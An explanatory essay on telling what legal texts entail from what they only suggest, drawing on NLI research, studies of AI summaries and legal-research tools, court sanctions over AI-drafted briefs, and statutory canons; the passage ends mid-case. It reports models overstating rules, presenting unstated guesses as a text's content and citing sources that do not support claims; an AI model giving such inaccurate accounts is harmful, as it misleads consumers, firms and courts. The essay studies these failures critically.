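# Teaching AI systems to separate what a legal text entails from what it only suggests

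## What does it mean for a legal text to entail something rather than suggest it?

Statutes, regulations and contracts settle some questions, suggest answers to others and leave the rest open. Anyone who acts on such a text needs to know which is which. A company that mistakes a suggestion for a rule may destroy files it was free to keep, and a tenant may give up a right that the lease did not affect. Logicians and linguists have terms for the difference between what a text guarantees and what it only suggests. Computer scientists adapted some of those terms when they began to test whether machines could understand text.

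A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text is likely to follow a given passage. Developers usually train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. People now ask such models to summarise contracts and answer questions about regulations. The models invent facts and citations, but according to *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (Wang and Gilpin, 2026), the central problem is that they also draw inferences the source does not support and present them as if it did. Over-inference here means reporting something as the content of a text when the text does not entail it.

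### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Take an invented rule:

> A supplier may keep customer records for up to two years if the customer agrees in writing.

A summary of it might plausibly contain any of these statements:

- With the customer's written agreement, a supplier may keep the records for one year.
- Without written agreement, a supplier may not keep the records.
- The supplier must delete the records after two years.
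- The customer can withdraw the agreement.
- The supplier must keep the records for two years.

Only the one about keeping records for one year follows from the rule.

A text entails a statement if the statement cannot be false while the text is true. It contradicts the statement if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise the statement is neutral, which some datasets label "unknown" or "not mentioned". Wang and Gilpin write this as a pair of tests, with P for the text (the premise) and H for the statement (the hypothesis). P entails H if and only if P ∧ ¬H ("P and not H") is unsatisfiable, meaning that no possible situation makes it true. P contradicts H if and only if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable.

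A reader can run the test by hand by looking for a situation in which the rule holds but the statement is false. Take the statement that the supplier may keep a customer's records for one year if she has signed. It would be false if a customer had signed and the supplier could not keep her records for one year. But one year lies within "up to two years", so the rule does not hold in that situation. Every attempt fails in the same way, so the rule entails the statement. The statement "This customer has agreed in writing, and the supplier may not keep her records even for a month" contradicts the rule, because no situation makes both true. The rule leaves open whether customers may withdraw consent, because it could hold both in a legal system that lets them change their minds and in one where a signature binds them for the full term.

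A neutral statement may still be quite likely. MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, reproduces a problem from FraCaS, a test suite that linguists wrote in the 1990s. The problem is to decide whether Jones signed the contract, given that either Smith, Jones or Anderson signed it. The right answer is "unknown", because the premise narrows the possible signers to three people but doesn't settle whether Jones signed.

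Entailment holds between claims that can be true or false. Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Truth Matters* that commands are neither, so strictly nothing follows from one. This matters for law because statutes are full of what look like commands. The solution is to treat "the supplier must delete the records" as a claim about the legal position, true wherever the supplier has that duty, rather than as an order to the supplier.

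The other complication is inconsistency. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, note that a self-contradictory text strictly implies everything, because no situation makes it true. Under the test as written, a contract that sets a single notice period at thirty days in one clause and at sixty in another would both entail and contradict every statement. Anyone applying the test should first check that the text is consistent on its own.

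### Implicature, and how to cancel it

"Neutral" seems a poor description of the ban on keeping records without agreement, because most people who read the rule would infer that ban. They would assume that the drafter had no reason to mention agreement if suppliers could keep the records regardless, so they would read "if" as "only if".

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the study of such cases its vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* illustrates his distinction with a short exchange: Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. Barb has not said that she is staying away, and her sentence does not mean it, but she has conveyed it. Grice called what she conveyed an implicature. For written rules, a serviceable definition is something a reader infers from the choice of words, which the writer could cancel without contradiction.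 (In Grice's own usage it is the speaker who implicates and the hearer who infers. A statute has no single speaker, which is one reason why courts have doctrines of their own about implied meaning.)

Cancellation is what makes the idea usable. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, yet a speaker can add "indeed, all do" and remain perfectly consistent. Linguists call this a scalar implicature: from a weaker word the hearer infers the denial of a stronger one. Now add a further clause to the supplier's rule:

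> A supplier must keep records relevant to tax for six years, whether or not the customer agrees.

The two provisions are consistent. Where both are in force, suppliers may keep some records without agreement, so the ban is false while the original rule still holds. The tax clause therefore describes the situation required by the P ∧ ¬H test. The one-year statement can't be made false in this way, because a clause forbidding suppliers from keeping any record for a year, even with written agreement, would contradict the rule.

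The tax clause also defeats the inferred duty to delete the records after two years. That duty rests on a scalar implicature, since a drafter who meant to allow three years would presumably have written "three". The phrase "up to two years" limits only this permission, and a different provision may grant a longer one. Even if no other provision did, a ban on keeping the records would not entail a duty to delete them, because the supplier might be able to return them to the customer.

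Silence can also support more than one inference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and she answers that some do. Gina conveys that she does not know whether the rest do. Similarly, a drafter who wrote a section on consent may have left the cases without consent to another section.

The cancellation test relies on whether a statement sounds coherent, which can be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that "Tom's age is 67, but not prime" sounds coherent, although it is necessarily false because 67 is prime. In a long statute, an added clause may sound harmless but contradict a definition forty pages away. Cancellation is a quick check, while entailment is defined by satisfiability: P entails H if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable.

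### Presupposition, bridging assumptions and misreading

Readers also infer a sentence's presuppositions, which are the background assumptions it depends on. "Have you cheated again?" is a fair question only if you have cheated before. Suppose the supplier's rule went on: "The supplier must stop keeping the records when the customer closes the account." The word "stop" presupposes that the supplier has been keeping them. A presupposition is harder to reject than an implicature. As Gubelmann and colleagues describe it, replying "this is not true" rejects what someone claims, but rejecting what the claim presupposes takes more work. A sentence can also entail what it presupposes, so inferring a presupposition is not always an over-inference. For example, "The supplier knows that the customer has agreed" both presupposes and entails that the customer has agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia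 of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, philosophers since Strawson in 1952 have offered a number of technical definitions of presupposition that do not coincide.

A bridging assumption is an unstated premise that someone must add before a conclusion follows. The ban on keeping records without agreement needs one, such as the assumption that nobody may keep customer records unless this Act permits it, and that no other section permits it. The ban follows strictly from P and that assumption together. If we start instead from the principle that people may do whatever the law does not forbid, the supplier's rule, though its words are unchanged, gives no ground for the ban by itself.

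An implicature and a bridging assumption can lead to the same conclusion, as they do with the ban. An implicature arises from how the drafter worded the text, while a bridging assumption can come from anywhere, including other statutes, trade habit and general knowledge. For example, nothing in the wording suggests whether customers can withdraw consent, so a reader who reports that they can is relying on a bridging assumption, perhaps from a data-protection law or similar contracts.

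Reading the text as a duty to keep records for two years is a mistake, since it turns "may" into "must" and a maximum into a fixed term. Even so, the strict test may well return "neutral" rather than "contradiction", because a tax law could impose exactly this duty, and a supplier who must keep records is also permitted to keep them. (Anyone who takes "may" to include a freedom to stop early would answer "contradiction".) The wording suggests that there is no such duty, since "may" normally conveys a choice. "Neutral" means only that the text does not settle the matter, so the label can cover both a conclusion that most careful readers would draw and a mistake that none of them would make.

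### The looser definition in language research

Computer scientists call the task of assigning these three labels natural language inference (NLI) or, by an older name still in use, recognising textual entailment. Much of the field has used a looser notion of entailment than the one above. For the first shared competition on the task, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, held that a text T entails a hypothesis H if people who read T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true". *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used that definition in 2011.

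The guidelines from Dagan and colleagues accept inferences that are very probable without being certain. One example text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state, and the official answer is that this entails that Yemen's national language is Arabic. Another mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. Dagan and colleagues concede that he could in theory have been wounded and died in 1994, but they still mark "died in 1993" as true. Annotators could also assume common knowledge of the news domain, such as that a company has a chief executive, but not highly specific facts.

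This made sense because Dagan and colleagues wanted one test for search engines, question answering and summarisation, whose users accept highly plausible conclusions for practical purposes. Strict methods also rarely worked on such material at the time. MacCartney reports that when Bos and Markert applied a leading semantic interpreter to the first competition's test set in 2005, they found formal proofs for fewer than 4% of the problems, and a quarter of those proofs were wrong.

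The linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued in 2005 that the datasets mixed several kinds of inference under one label. According to Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, they preferred the term "textual inference" because the examples called for entailments, conversational implicatures, conventional implicatures (those carried by the meaning of a word such as "therefore") and world knowledge. They held that nobody could expect a language system to know what goes on in the world, but that a system that could not handle textual inferences had no claim to understand language.

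Christopher Manning of Stanford agreed that "entailment" was the wrong word for the task, because the task differed so much from the linguists' definition. But his view of what machines should be able to do was closer to that of Dagan and colleagues. The abstract of an April 2006 talk in Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* describes the goal as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires. From a report that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farm subsidies in Europe and the US, a system should conclude that the US has farm subsidies, a presupposition most readers would accept without noticing.

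All sides agreed that people draw these inferences, but they differed over whether one label should cover them all. The answer depends a good deal on the use. If "entailed" sometimes means "almost certainly", that matters little to someone searching news archives but is a serious problem for a compliance officer. Typical readers would probably label the no-consent ban "entailed", and the tax clause shows that it can be false.

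The typical-reader standard is also less stable than it looks. In the first competition, two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, then removed another 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial. Teams that later checked parts of the remaining data agreed with the official answers 91% to 96% of the time, which MacCartney cites as very good agreement among human judges. But those rates were measured after a third of the examples had been removed, and that third surely included many hard questions of legal reading.

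Korman and colleagues broadly favor the looser notion and tried to repair it. They count "some of the passengers died" as a textual entailment of "most of the passengers survived", although the second sentence would be true if everyone had lived. But they don't accept mere likelihood as entailment. If John entered a raffle with a million tickets, he very probably lost, but his entry doesn't entail that he did. Under their revised definition, T entails H if a typical reader would be justified in inferring H outright from T. For contracts, this rules out reporting that customers can withdraw consent merely because nearly all such contracts let them.

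Some inferences that hold under the strict notion also fail under the looser one. Under the guidelines for the fifth competition, "30 people were killed" did not entail "27 people died", although strictly thirty deaths include twenty-seven. Korman and colleagues suggest that this was presumably because the smaller number reads as "only 27". The one-year statement can mislead in the same way. The supplier's rule entails it, but a customer who reads only "the supplier may keep your records for one year" will take one year to be the limit.

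The definition of contradiction has also loosened. The textbook chapter *Recognizing Textual Entailment* says that a text contradicts a hypothesis when a human reader would call the hypothesis "highly unlikely to be true". The instructions for MultiNLI, a collection of some 433,000 sentence pairs widely used to train models, asked crowdworkers for a sentence that was "definitely correct" given the premise "and what you know about the world". Gubelmann and colleagues interpret the second phrase as allowing implicit but uncontroversial premises. In law, the parties are often arguing about whether a premise is uncontroversial.

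### The strict reading and the lawyer's reading

The dispute over what a legal text entails is between two ways of reading. The strict reading accepts only what follows from the text without bridging assumptions. The lawyer's reading also accepts what follows from the text together with the background law and conventions that a trained lawyer would supply. Wang and Gilpin argue that these are different modes of reasoning, not higher and lower levels of rigour, which seems right. If consent can be withdrawn only because of a statute outside the contract, a lawyer can correctly tell a client that it can be withdrawn, but would be wrong to say that the contract provides for it.

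Korman and colleagues give a precise version of the second reading by defining textual entailment relative to a group of readers. For example, "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for chemists, who know that both names refer to the same compound, but not for people without that training. If the readers are lawyers, the definition comes close to the lawyer's reading. A weakness remains, because lawyers from different jurisdictions, or on opposite sides of a case, bring different background knowledge to a text.

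Adding a sentence to a legal text never removes a strict entailment, because whatever follows from P also follows from P together with anything else. But it can remove an inference that the text only suggests, as the tax clause did with the no-consent ban. A model that sees only an extract of a contract therefore risks drawing suggested inferences that the rest of the contract may cancel.

Other provisions in a statute can complicate even this. Suppose a later section says that, notwithstanding the supplier's rule, no supplier may keep health records. Read literally, the two provisions conflict, and a lawyer reads the later one as an exception to the earlier one. The one-year statement still follows from the original sentence, but under the statute as a whole it is no longer true of every record. A claim of entailment therefore needs to specify whether P is the original sentence or the whole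 statute.

Wang and Gilpin applied the strict test to ContractNLI, a benchmark of real contracts labelled by legally trained annotators, and found that a substantial share of the labels changed, mostly from entailment to neutral. For such neutral labels, they propose software that would compute the smallest set of extra premises needed to turn "neutral" into "entailed" or "contradicted", and then ask a lawyer whether contract law or the context supplies them. For the supplier's rule, the question might be whether any other law forbids keeping customer records without consent. If the lawyer answers yes, the ban holds on the lawyer's reading and the missing premise is recorded. If the answer is no, the rule leaves open whether the supplier may keep records without consent.

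## How do AI summaries and answers say more than the rule does?

A lawyer who adds a premise to reach a conclusion knows she has added it, but someone who reads only an AI summary can't tell whether the model has done the same. If the summary states that suppliers may not keep records without agreement, the sentence would look the same whether the rule contains that ban or the model inferred it.

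### Five ways to overstate a rule

The smallest change is to a single verb. Dewri (2025) observes in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* that models sometimes replace weak verbs such as "might" and "could" with "must" and "will". If a summary of the supplier's rule turns "may keep" into "must keep", a compliance team will pay to store and protect two years of records that the firm was free to delete. Consumers are more likely to lose from an overstated promise. If a policy says that a company "may" warn users about a data breach and the summary says that it "will", a customer could wait for a warning that the company never promised to send.

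A summary can also drop a condition or an exception. "Suppliers may keep customer records for up to two years" leaves out the written agreement. A firm that relied on this summary could keep records that the rule gives it no permission to keep, and a customer might sign the form without realising that she could refuse. The harm depends on what the missing words qualified. People feel safer than they are when a summary leaves out the exception to a permission. Leaving out a limit on a duty creates unnecessary work instead. If a summary of the tax clause omitted the words "relevant to tax", for example, the firm would store every record for six years.

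Widening a rule's scope does similar damage. If a summary changes "customer records" to "personal data", the firm may start collecting signed forms from its own staff, whom the rule doesn't mention. Dewri gives the example of a summary that refers to "business partners" without separating a company's affiliates from its advertisers. A customer willing to share her address with an affiliate may not know that she is also agreeing to share it with advertisers.

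Privacy policies often open with general assurances, such as a commitment to adopt the latest security technology. Dewri warns that a model may fail to distinguish these from descriptions of what the company does. A consumer who reads in the model's summary that the company uses the latest security may upload a passport scan she would otherwise have withheld. A compliance team checking a vendor may record a safeguard that the vendor has not put in place.

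Finally, a model can answer a question that the text leaves open, such as whether a customer can withdraw her agreement. If the answer is yes, she may sign because she believes she has a right that she doesn't have, and if it is no, she may never use a right that another law gives her. The firm could likewise build a withdrawal procedure that no law requires, or leave out a required one.

### GPT-4o on a privacy policy

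Dewri tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the privacy policy of IEEE, a professional association for engineers. Each prompt contained one question and the full policy, which is about 2,800 words long. The model always had the relevant text, so a failed search can't explain its mistakes.

When asked whether users could opt out of data collection, GPT-4o answered "Yes". It explained that registered users could review and correct their data, and that they could use the unsubscribe method in IEEE's messages "to opt-out of data collection". According to Dewri, the policy lets users edit their data and unsubscribe from communications, and it gives a contact address for concerns about personal data, but it doesn't mention whether they can opt out of collection altogether. The accurate answer was that the policy doesn't settle the question. A user who followed GPT-4o's advice would stop receiving newsletters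 and might wrongly believe that IEEE had stopped collecting her data.

Another question was whether IEEE would comply with a request to erase the user's data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The policy states that IEEE complies with all applicable privacy laws, including the GDPR. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions, such as when a company needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. GPT-4o again began with "Yes". It repeated the policy's general statement, added that users "may have certain rights", and explained how to send a request, but it did not mention the exceptions. By opening with "Yes", it turned a general assurance into a prediction about one person's request.

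When Dewri added the sentence "Provide a comprehensive answer", GPT-4o produced a paragraph explaining that the right to erasure is not absolute and listing several exceptions. So the model could supply the exceptions, but the plain question didn't bring them out. This is awkward for consumers, since someone who doesn't know that a right has exceptions has little reason to ask for a fuller answer. (The exceptions come from the GDPR and not from IEEE's policy, so the fuller answer belongs to the lawyer's reading.)

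The wording of the question also mattered when Dewri asked GPT-4o to summarise why IEEE collects each type of data. For dates of birth, the model wrote that the policy did not explicitly mention a purpose, and then suggested some usual ones. In the same answer, it wrote that IEEE collects emergency contacts to ensure the user's safety and coordinate assistance. Those purposes are not in the policy, but the answer didn't mark them as guesses. When Dewri asked for purposes "explicitly stated in the policy", GPT-4o marked emergency contacts as having no stated purpose.

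These examples show that a model can overstate a short document even when it has the full text. Dewri chose them to illustrate types of error, so they don't show how often GPT-4o makes such errors. Dewri is particularly concerned about small organisations, which may use a model to check their own policies because they can't afford an expert review. They could face fines if the model wrongly classifies a policy as complying with the law.

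### Real sources that do not support the claim

Lawyers expect a citation for each claim, but the cited source may not exist or may not support the claim. A reader can catch an invented case by searching for it, but she has to read a real case to learn whether it supports the claim.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three research tools sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. Each tool searches a legal database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Vendors had advertised this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, as a way to stop models from inventing law. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that this promise holds only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool could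 meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even where the case was irrelevant.

The researchers compiled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned law that varies between jurisdictions or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. The team ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. A fourth person separately graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

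An answer counted as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The researchers call an answer with the second fault "misgrounded". Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
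| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that, in the same study, GPT-4, which answered without a database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The comparison puts GPT-4 at a slight disadvantage because the researchers instructed it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", and legal statements often need hedges to be accurate.

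These totals combine invented law, misused sources and ordinary legal errors, but readers can tell them apart in the study's published examples. Westlaw's tool invented law when it cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. More of the examples involve real sources. Lexis+ AI reported that a Missouri statute made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the statute down. Ask Practical Law AI wrote that courts could in theory admit a dying person's statement as evidence in any case that met certain conditions. The federal rule limits this to homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so the tool's answer was broader than the rule.

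The same tool also made the opposite mistake. It answered that people could sue the United States for certain wrongs by federal officers only if the officers were searching, seizing evidence or making arrests at the time. According to the article it cited, the wrong need not occur during any of these activities. The invented condition might have led someone to give up a good claim.

Better search would not prevent all of this. Magesh and colleagues found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool, often when the documents it had retrieved looked relevant and helpful. The share was 49% for Ask Practical Law AI and 28% for Lexis+ AI.

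The questions were deliberately difficult, and the researchers don't offer these percentages as an estimate of how often the tools fail in everyday use. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. The tools have changed since 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test. The study also covered research across the whole of the law, where an answer can be wrong because the tool found an outdated case, so 17% to 33% is not how often summaries overstate a given statute or contract.

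In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform. Farris was appealing an increase in his sentence for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. The judges questioned three citations. The cited authorities were real, but none contained the quotations attributed to them. The briefs also misdescribed two earlier decisions. They claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld it. The court did set aside an increase in *United States v. Anthony*, but because of a counting method that had no bearing on Farris's case. The briefs quoted the *Anthony* court as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded supervising someone.

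The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly, although he had spent six hours on it. The judges held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. They removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. His client, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

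Earlier in 2026 the same court had dealt with both kinds of failure in one case. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* describes *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), in which two lawyers had submitted more than 24 fake citations. They had also cited sources that did not contain the quoted words or did not support the lawyers' claims. In February 2026 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief that was written largely or wholly with AI and made claims the case law did not support. Such cases can't show how common the problem is, because they include only errors that someone noticed.

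### How often summaries overstate

Scores for legal summaries don't necessarily measure overstatement. In *BOE-XSUM*, Fernández García, de la Rosa and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise Spanish decrees and official notices in at most 280 characters. The best model they trained for the task reached 41.6% accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1, without such training, reached 33.5%. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the poor summaries overstated the source and how many were only vague or incomplete.

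*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measures the problem more directly, in science. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of research papers from ten models, the newest tested in March 2025. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding: dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients in general; changing the past tense to the present; and turning a description into a recommendation.

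One paper found that a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, some of whom were also taking other treatments. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". It left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion. When simply asked to summarise the same abstracts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced broad conclusions for 40, DeepSeek for 46, ChatGPT-4o for 65 and Llama 3.3 70B for 89. Across the whole analysis, however, the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of full-length medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for a journal. The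 odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies often made the results worse. The count rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, though it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Dewri's case, by contrast, the wording "explicitly stated" improved the answer. This may be because Dewri's wording specified what to include, while a general ban on inaccuracies doesn't define what counts as inaccurate. Neither study tested that explanation.

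Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly to blame. Developers often adjust models using human ratings, and people may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to one full of qualifications. If so, the same preference would probably affect summaries of legal texts, where most of the qualifications matter. But the percentages don't apply to legal summaries. Statutes are usually written in the present tense already, so a shift from past to present tense means little in a summary of a statute, though it is a warning sign in a summary of an experiment.

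### Why automatic judges miss a dropped exception

Few organisations can pay a lawyer to check every summary, so many use an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the summary with its source and flags problems. These judges are much better at checking the claims in a summary than at noticing omissions.

The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy omitted a fact that the consultation had established, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement. They then measured how often an LLM judge scored the flawed copy below the sound note, where guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94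 for added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

According to Fox and colleagues, the gap exists because a judge can check a sentence in the note against the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no sentence to check. Suppose a summary says that a supplier may keep customer records for up to two years with written agreement, but leaves out another section of the statute that forbids keeping health records. A judge looking for support will find the original rule, which matches the summary almost word for word, and will probably approve the summary.

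Rewording the judge's instructions or taking a vote among several judgements did not solve the problem. Reversing the check helped, by first listing the facts in the source and then looking for each one in the note. But the better of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound notes. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. A legal summary could have the same fault if it mentioned the ban on health records under "Penalties" but stated the permission without any exception.

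A summary that omits an exception states the rule too broadly, so a judge could in principle catch the rule as a false statement. That might make a dropped exception easier to catch than a missing medical fact, since the rest of a note that omits an allergy can still be true. But the judge would have to connect the rule with an exception that may be many pages away.

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) used a similar method to check summaries that OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote of 200 Swiss court rulings. They had a model extract the facts and legal reasoning from each ruling and then look for each item in the summaries. When the prompt asked for a summary from the viewpoint of one side's attorney, the models were more selective about which facts they included than they were for neutral roles. Summaries tended to favour the assigned role even when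 the prompt also asked for balance. An attorney may want such a summary, but anyone else who receives it could mistake it for a neutral account.

Newer models have the same weakness when nobody tells them to look for omissions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (October 2026), Asgari, Ying and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models judge security reports against an inventory of known problems. With no checklist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had missed an important finding, Haiku 5.5 passed 83% of them, and Opus 5.5 passed 75%. With six checks written for each case, Sonnet caught every flawed report and still passed about 96% of the correct ones. Another checklist included a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory, and this caught even omissions the checklist's author had not foreseen. However, those judges were given the inventory,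 and for a statute someone would first have to list the exceptions.

A checklist can also be too strict. In a separate test on answers to questions about short passages, Asgari and colleagues included a check against inferences that went beyond what the source directly supported. The check rejected 21 or 22 of the 40 answers that human annotators had marked as faithful. It applied a stricter standard of support than the annotators, who had accepted modest inferences that combined several passages.

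## Which implied meanings does the law treat as part of the text?

The human annotators in Asgari and colleagues' test accepted modest inferences that failed a strict checklist. Judges often accept such inferences too. When they interpret statutes, they rely on canons, which are rules of thumb about what legal wording usually implies. They use separate tests for adding unwritten terms to contracts. But a canon creates only a presumption, and in some of the cases below, the US Supreme Court rejected an inference that a lower court had treated as part of a statute.

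### Conditions: when "if" means "only if"

The "if" in the supplier's rule suggests, but does not entail, that a supplier without written agreement may not keep customer records. Philosophers of language call this step from "if" to "only if" perfecting the conditional. In *Beyond Legislative Intent* (2024), Levenbook gives the example of a father who promises his son ten dollars if the boy washes the car within the hour. The son will assume that he gets nothing if he doesn't wash it, although his father could pay him anyway without breaking the promise.

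Politicians can exploit this habit. In an example Levenbook adapts from the legal philosopher Mark Greenberg, a healthcare bill provides that federally funded facilities may perform abortions if necessary to save the mother's life. Opponents of abortion will probably take the bill to rule out all other abortions in those facilities, and may support it for that reason. The wording leaves the other cases open, which may be what the sponsors want.

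Courts sometimes read "if" as "only if" without comment. Under the federal safety valve provision, a judge must sentence certain drug offenders without regard to the mandatory minimum "if the court finds" that they meet five criteria. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote that a defendant qualifies "only if" he meets them, and the dissenting justices did not dispute this.

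It is safe to infer that the safety valve applies only to defendants who meet its five criteria, because Congress set minimum sentences for these offences in other statutes, and a defendant who does not qualify for the exception still faces the minimum. But another subsection also lets judges go below the minimum when prosecutors ask them to reward a defendant's help in a case against someone else. A summary would therefore be wrong if it told drug offenders that they can escape the minimum only by meeting the five criteria.

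### Lists: when naming some things excludes the rest

A lease that allows the tenant to keep cats, dogs and birds entails that she may keep a cat and suggests that she may not keep a snake. Lawyers call the second inference *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, Latin for "expressing one thing excludes the other".

In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Echazabal* (2002), the Supreme Court explained when the inference fails. Mario Echazabal worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery. Chevron twice offered him a job and then withdrew the offer, because its doctors said that chemicals at the refinery would aggravate his liver disease. He sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which lets employers screen out disabled applicants with standards that are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Act says these standards "may include" a requirement not to endanger other people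 in the workplace. A federal agency's regulation also let employers consider danger to the worker himself. Echazabal argued that Congress had ruled this out by mentioning only danger to others.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the argument and held that the Act "makes it clear" that danger to the worker himself doesn't count. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, for three reasons. First, the words "may include" introduce an example, which suggests that the list isn't complete. Second, danger to others and danger to oneself were not paired consistently enough to show that Congress deliberately left one out. The agency had paired them in a regulation under an earlier disability law, but three other agencies had not. Third, the argument had no clear limit. The Act mentioned only people in the workplace, so the same logic would forbid a meat packer to turn away a job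 applicant who might infect its customers.

The Court also described circumstances in which the omission would have meant something. If the earlier law had referred simply to "threats to health", and the agency had read that to cover the worker's own health, then Congress would probably have meant a narrower rule by mentioning only threats to others in a new law. In fact Congress had reused the earlier law's wording. It might have thought the agency's reading mistaken or expected the agency to keep reading it the same way, and the justices saw "no way to tell".

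Because the Act left the question open, the justices deferred to the agency's regulation as a reasonable answer. The doctrine that let them do so, Chevron deference, is named after an earlier case involving the same oil company. The Supreme Court abandoned it in June 2024, according to ASAN's *The End of Chevron Deference and the Disability Community* (2024). A court facing Echazabal's question for the first time today would have to decide for itself what the Act allows, but the reasons for rejecting the inference from the list would be the same.

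A deadline can prompt a similar inference. Under a 1992 law on health benefits for retired coal miners, the Commissioner of Social Security "shall", before October 1, 1993, assign each retiree to a company that would help pay for the benefits. The Commissioner made many assignments late, and the companies argued that these were void. The law entailed a duty to act by the date, but the dispute was over whether it also took away the power to act afterwards. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Company*, six justices read the date as "a spur to prompt action" and upheld the late assignments, while three dissented. The U.S. Supreme Court (2003) reasoned that Congress would have said more if it had wanted such a counterintuitive limit.

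The companies also relied on *expressio unius*, because the law mentioned certain changes after the deadline but not late first assignments. The majority replied that the canon does not apply to every list. A 2015 decision in the Wisconsin Law Journal quotes the test, which requires the listed items to belong to an "associated group or series", so that a reader can infer that Congress left the others out on purpose.

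The judges in that 2015 case thought the test was met. Federal law lists the kinds of property that the government cannot take to collect certain criminal debts, and private disability insurance is not among them. The judges called the canon "somewhat 'beleaguered'" but still compelling, and declined to add an exemption. The inference is strongest when a list sets out exceptions to a general rule, as this one did. Property not on the list falls under the general rule, much as a defendant who does not qualify for the safety valve falls under the minimum sentence.

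In *National Labor Relations Board v. SW General, Inc.* (2017), a party used the canon to try to narrow a ban. A 1998 statute governs who may temporarily fill a vacant government post that needs the Senate's approval. Under subsection (a)(1), the first assistant to the post "shall" step in. Subsections (a)(2) and (a)(3) let the president choose another Senate-approved official or a senior employee instead. Subsection (b)(1) provides that, "notwithstanding subsection (a)(1)", a person nominated for the permanent post may not fill it temporarily unless he recently spent at least 90 days as its first assistant.

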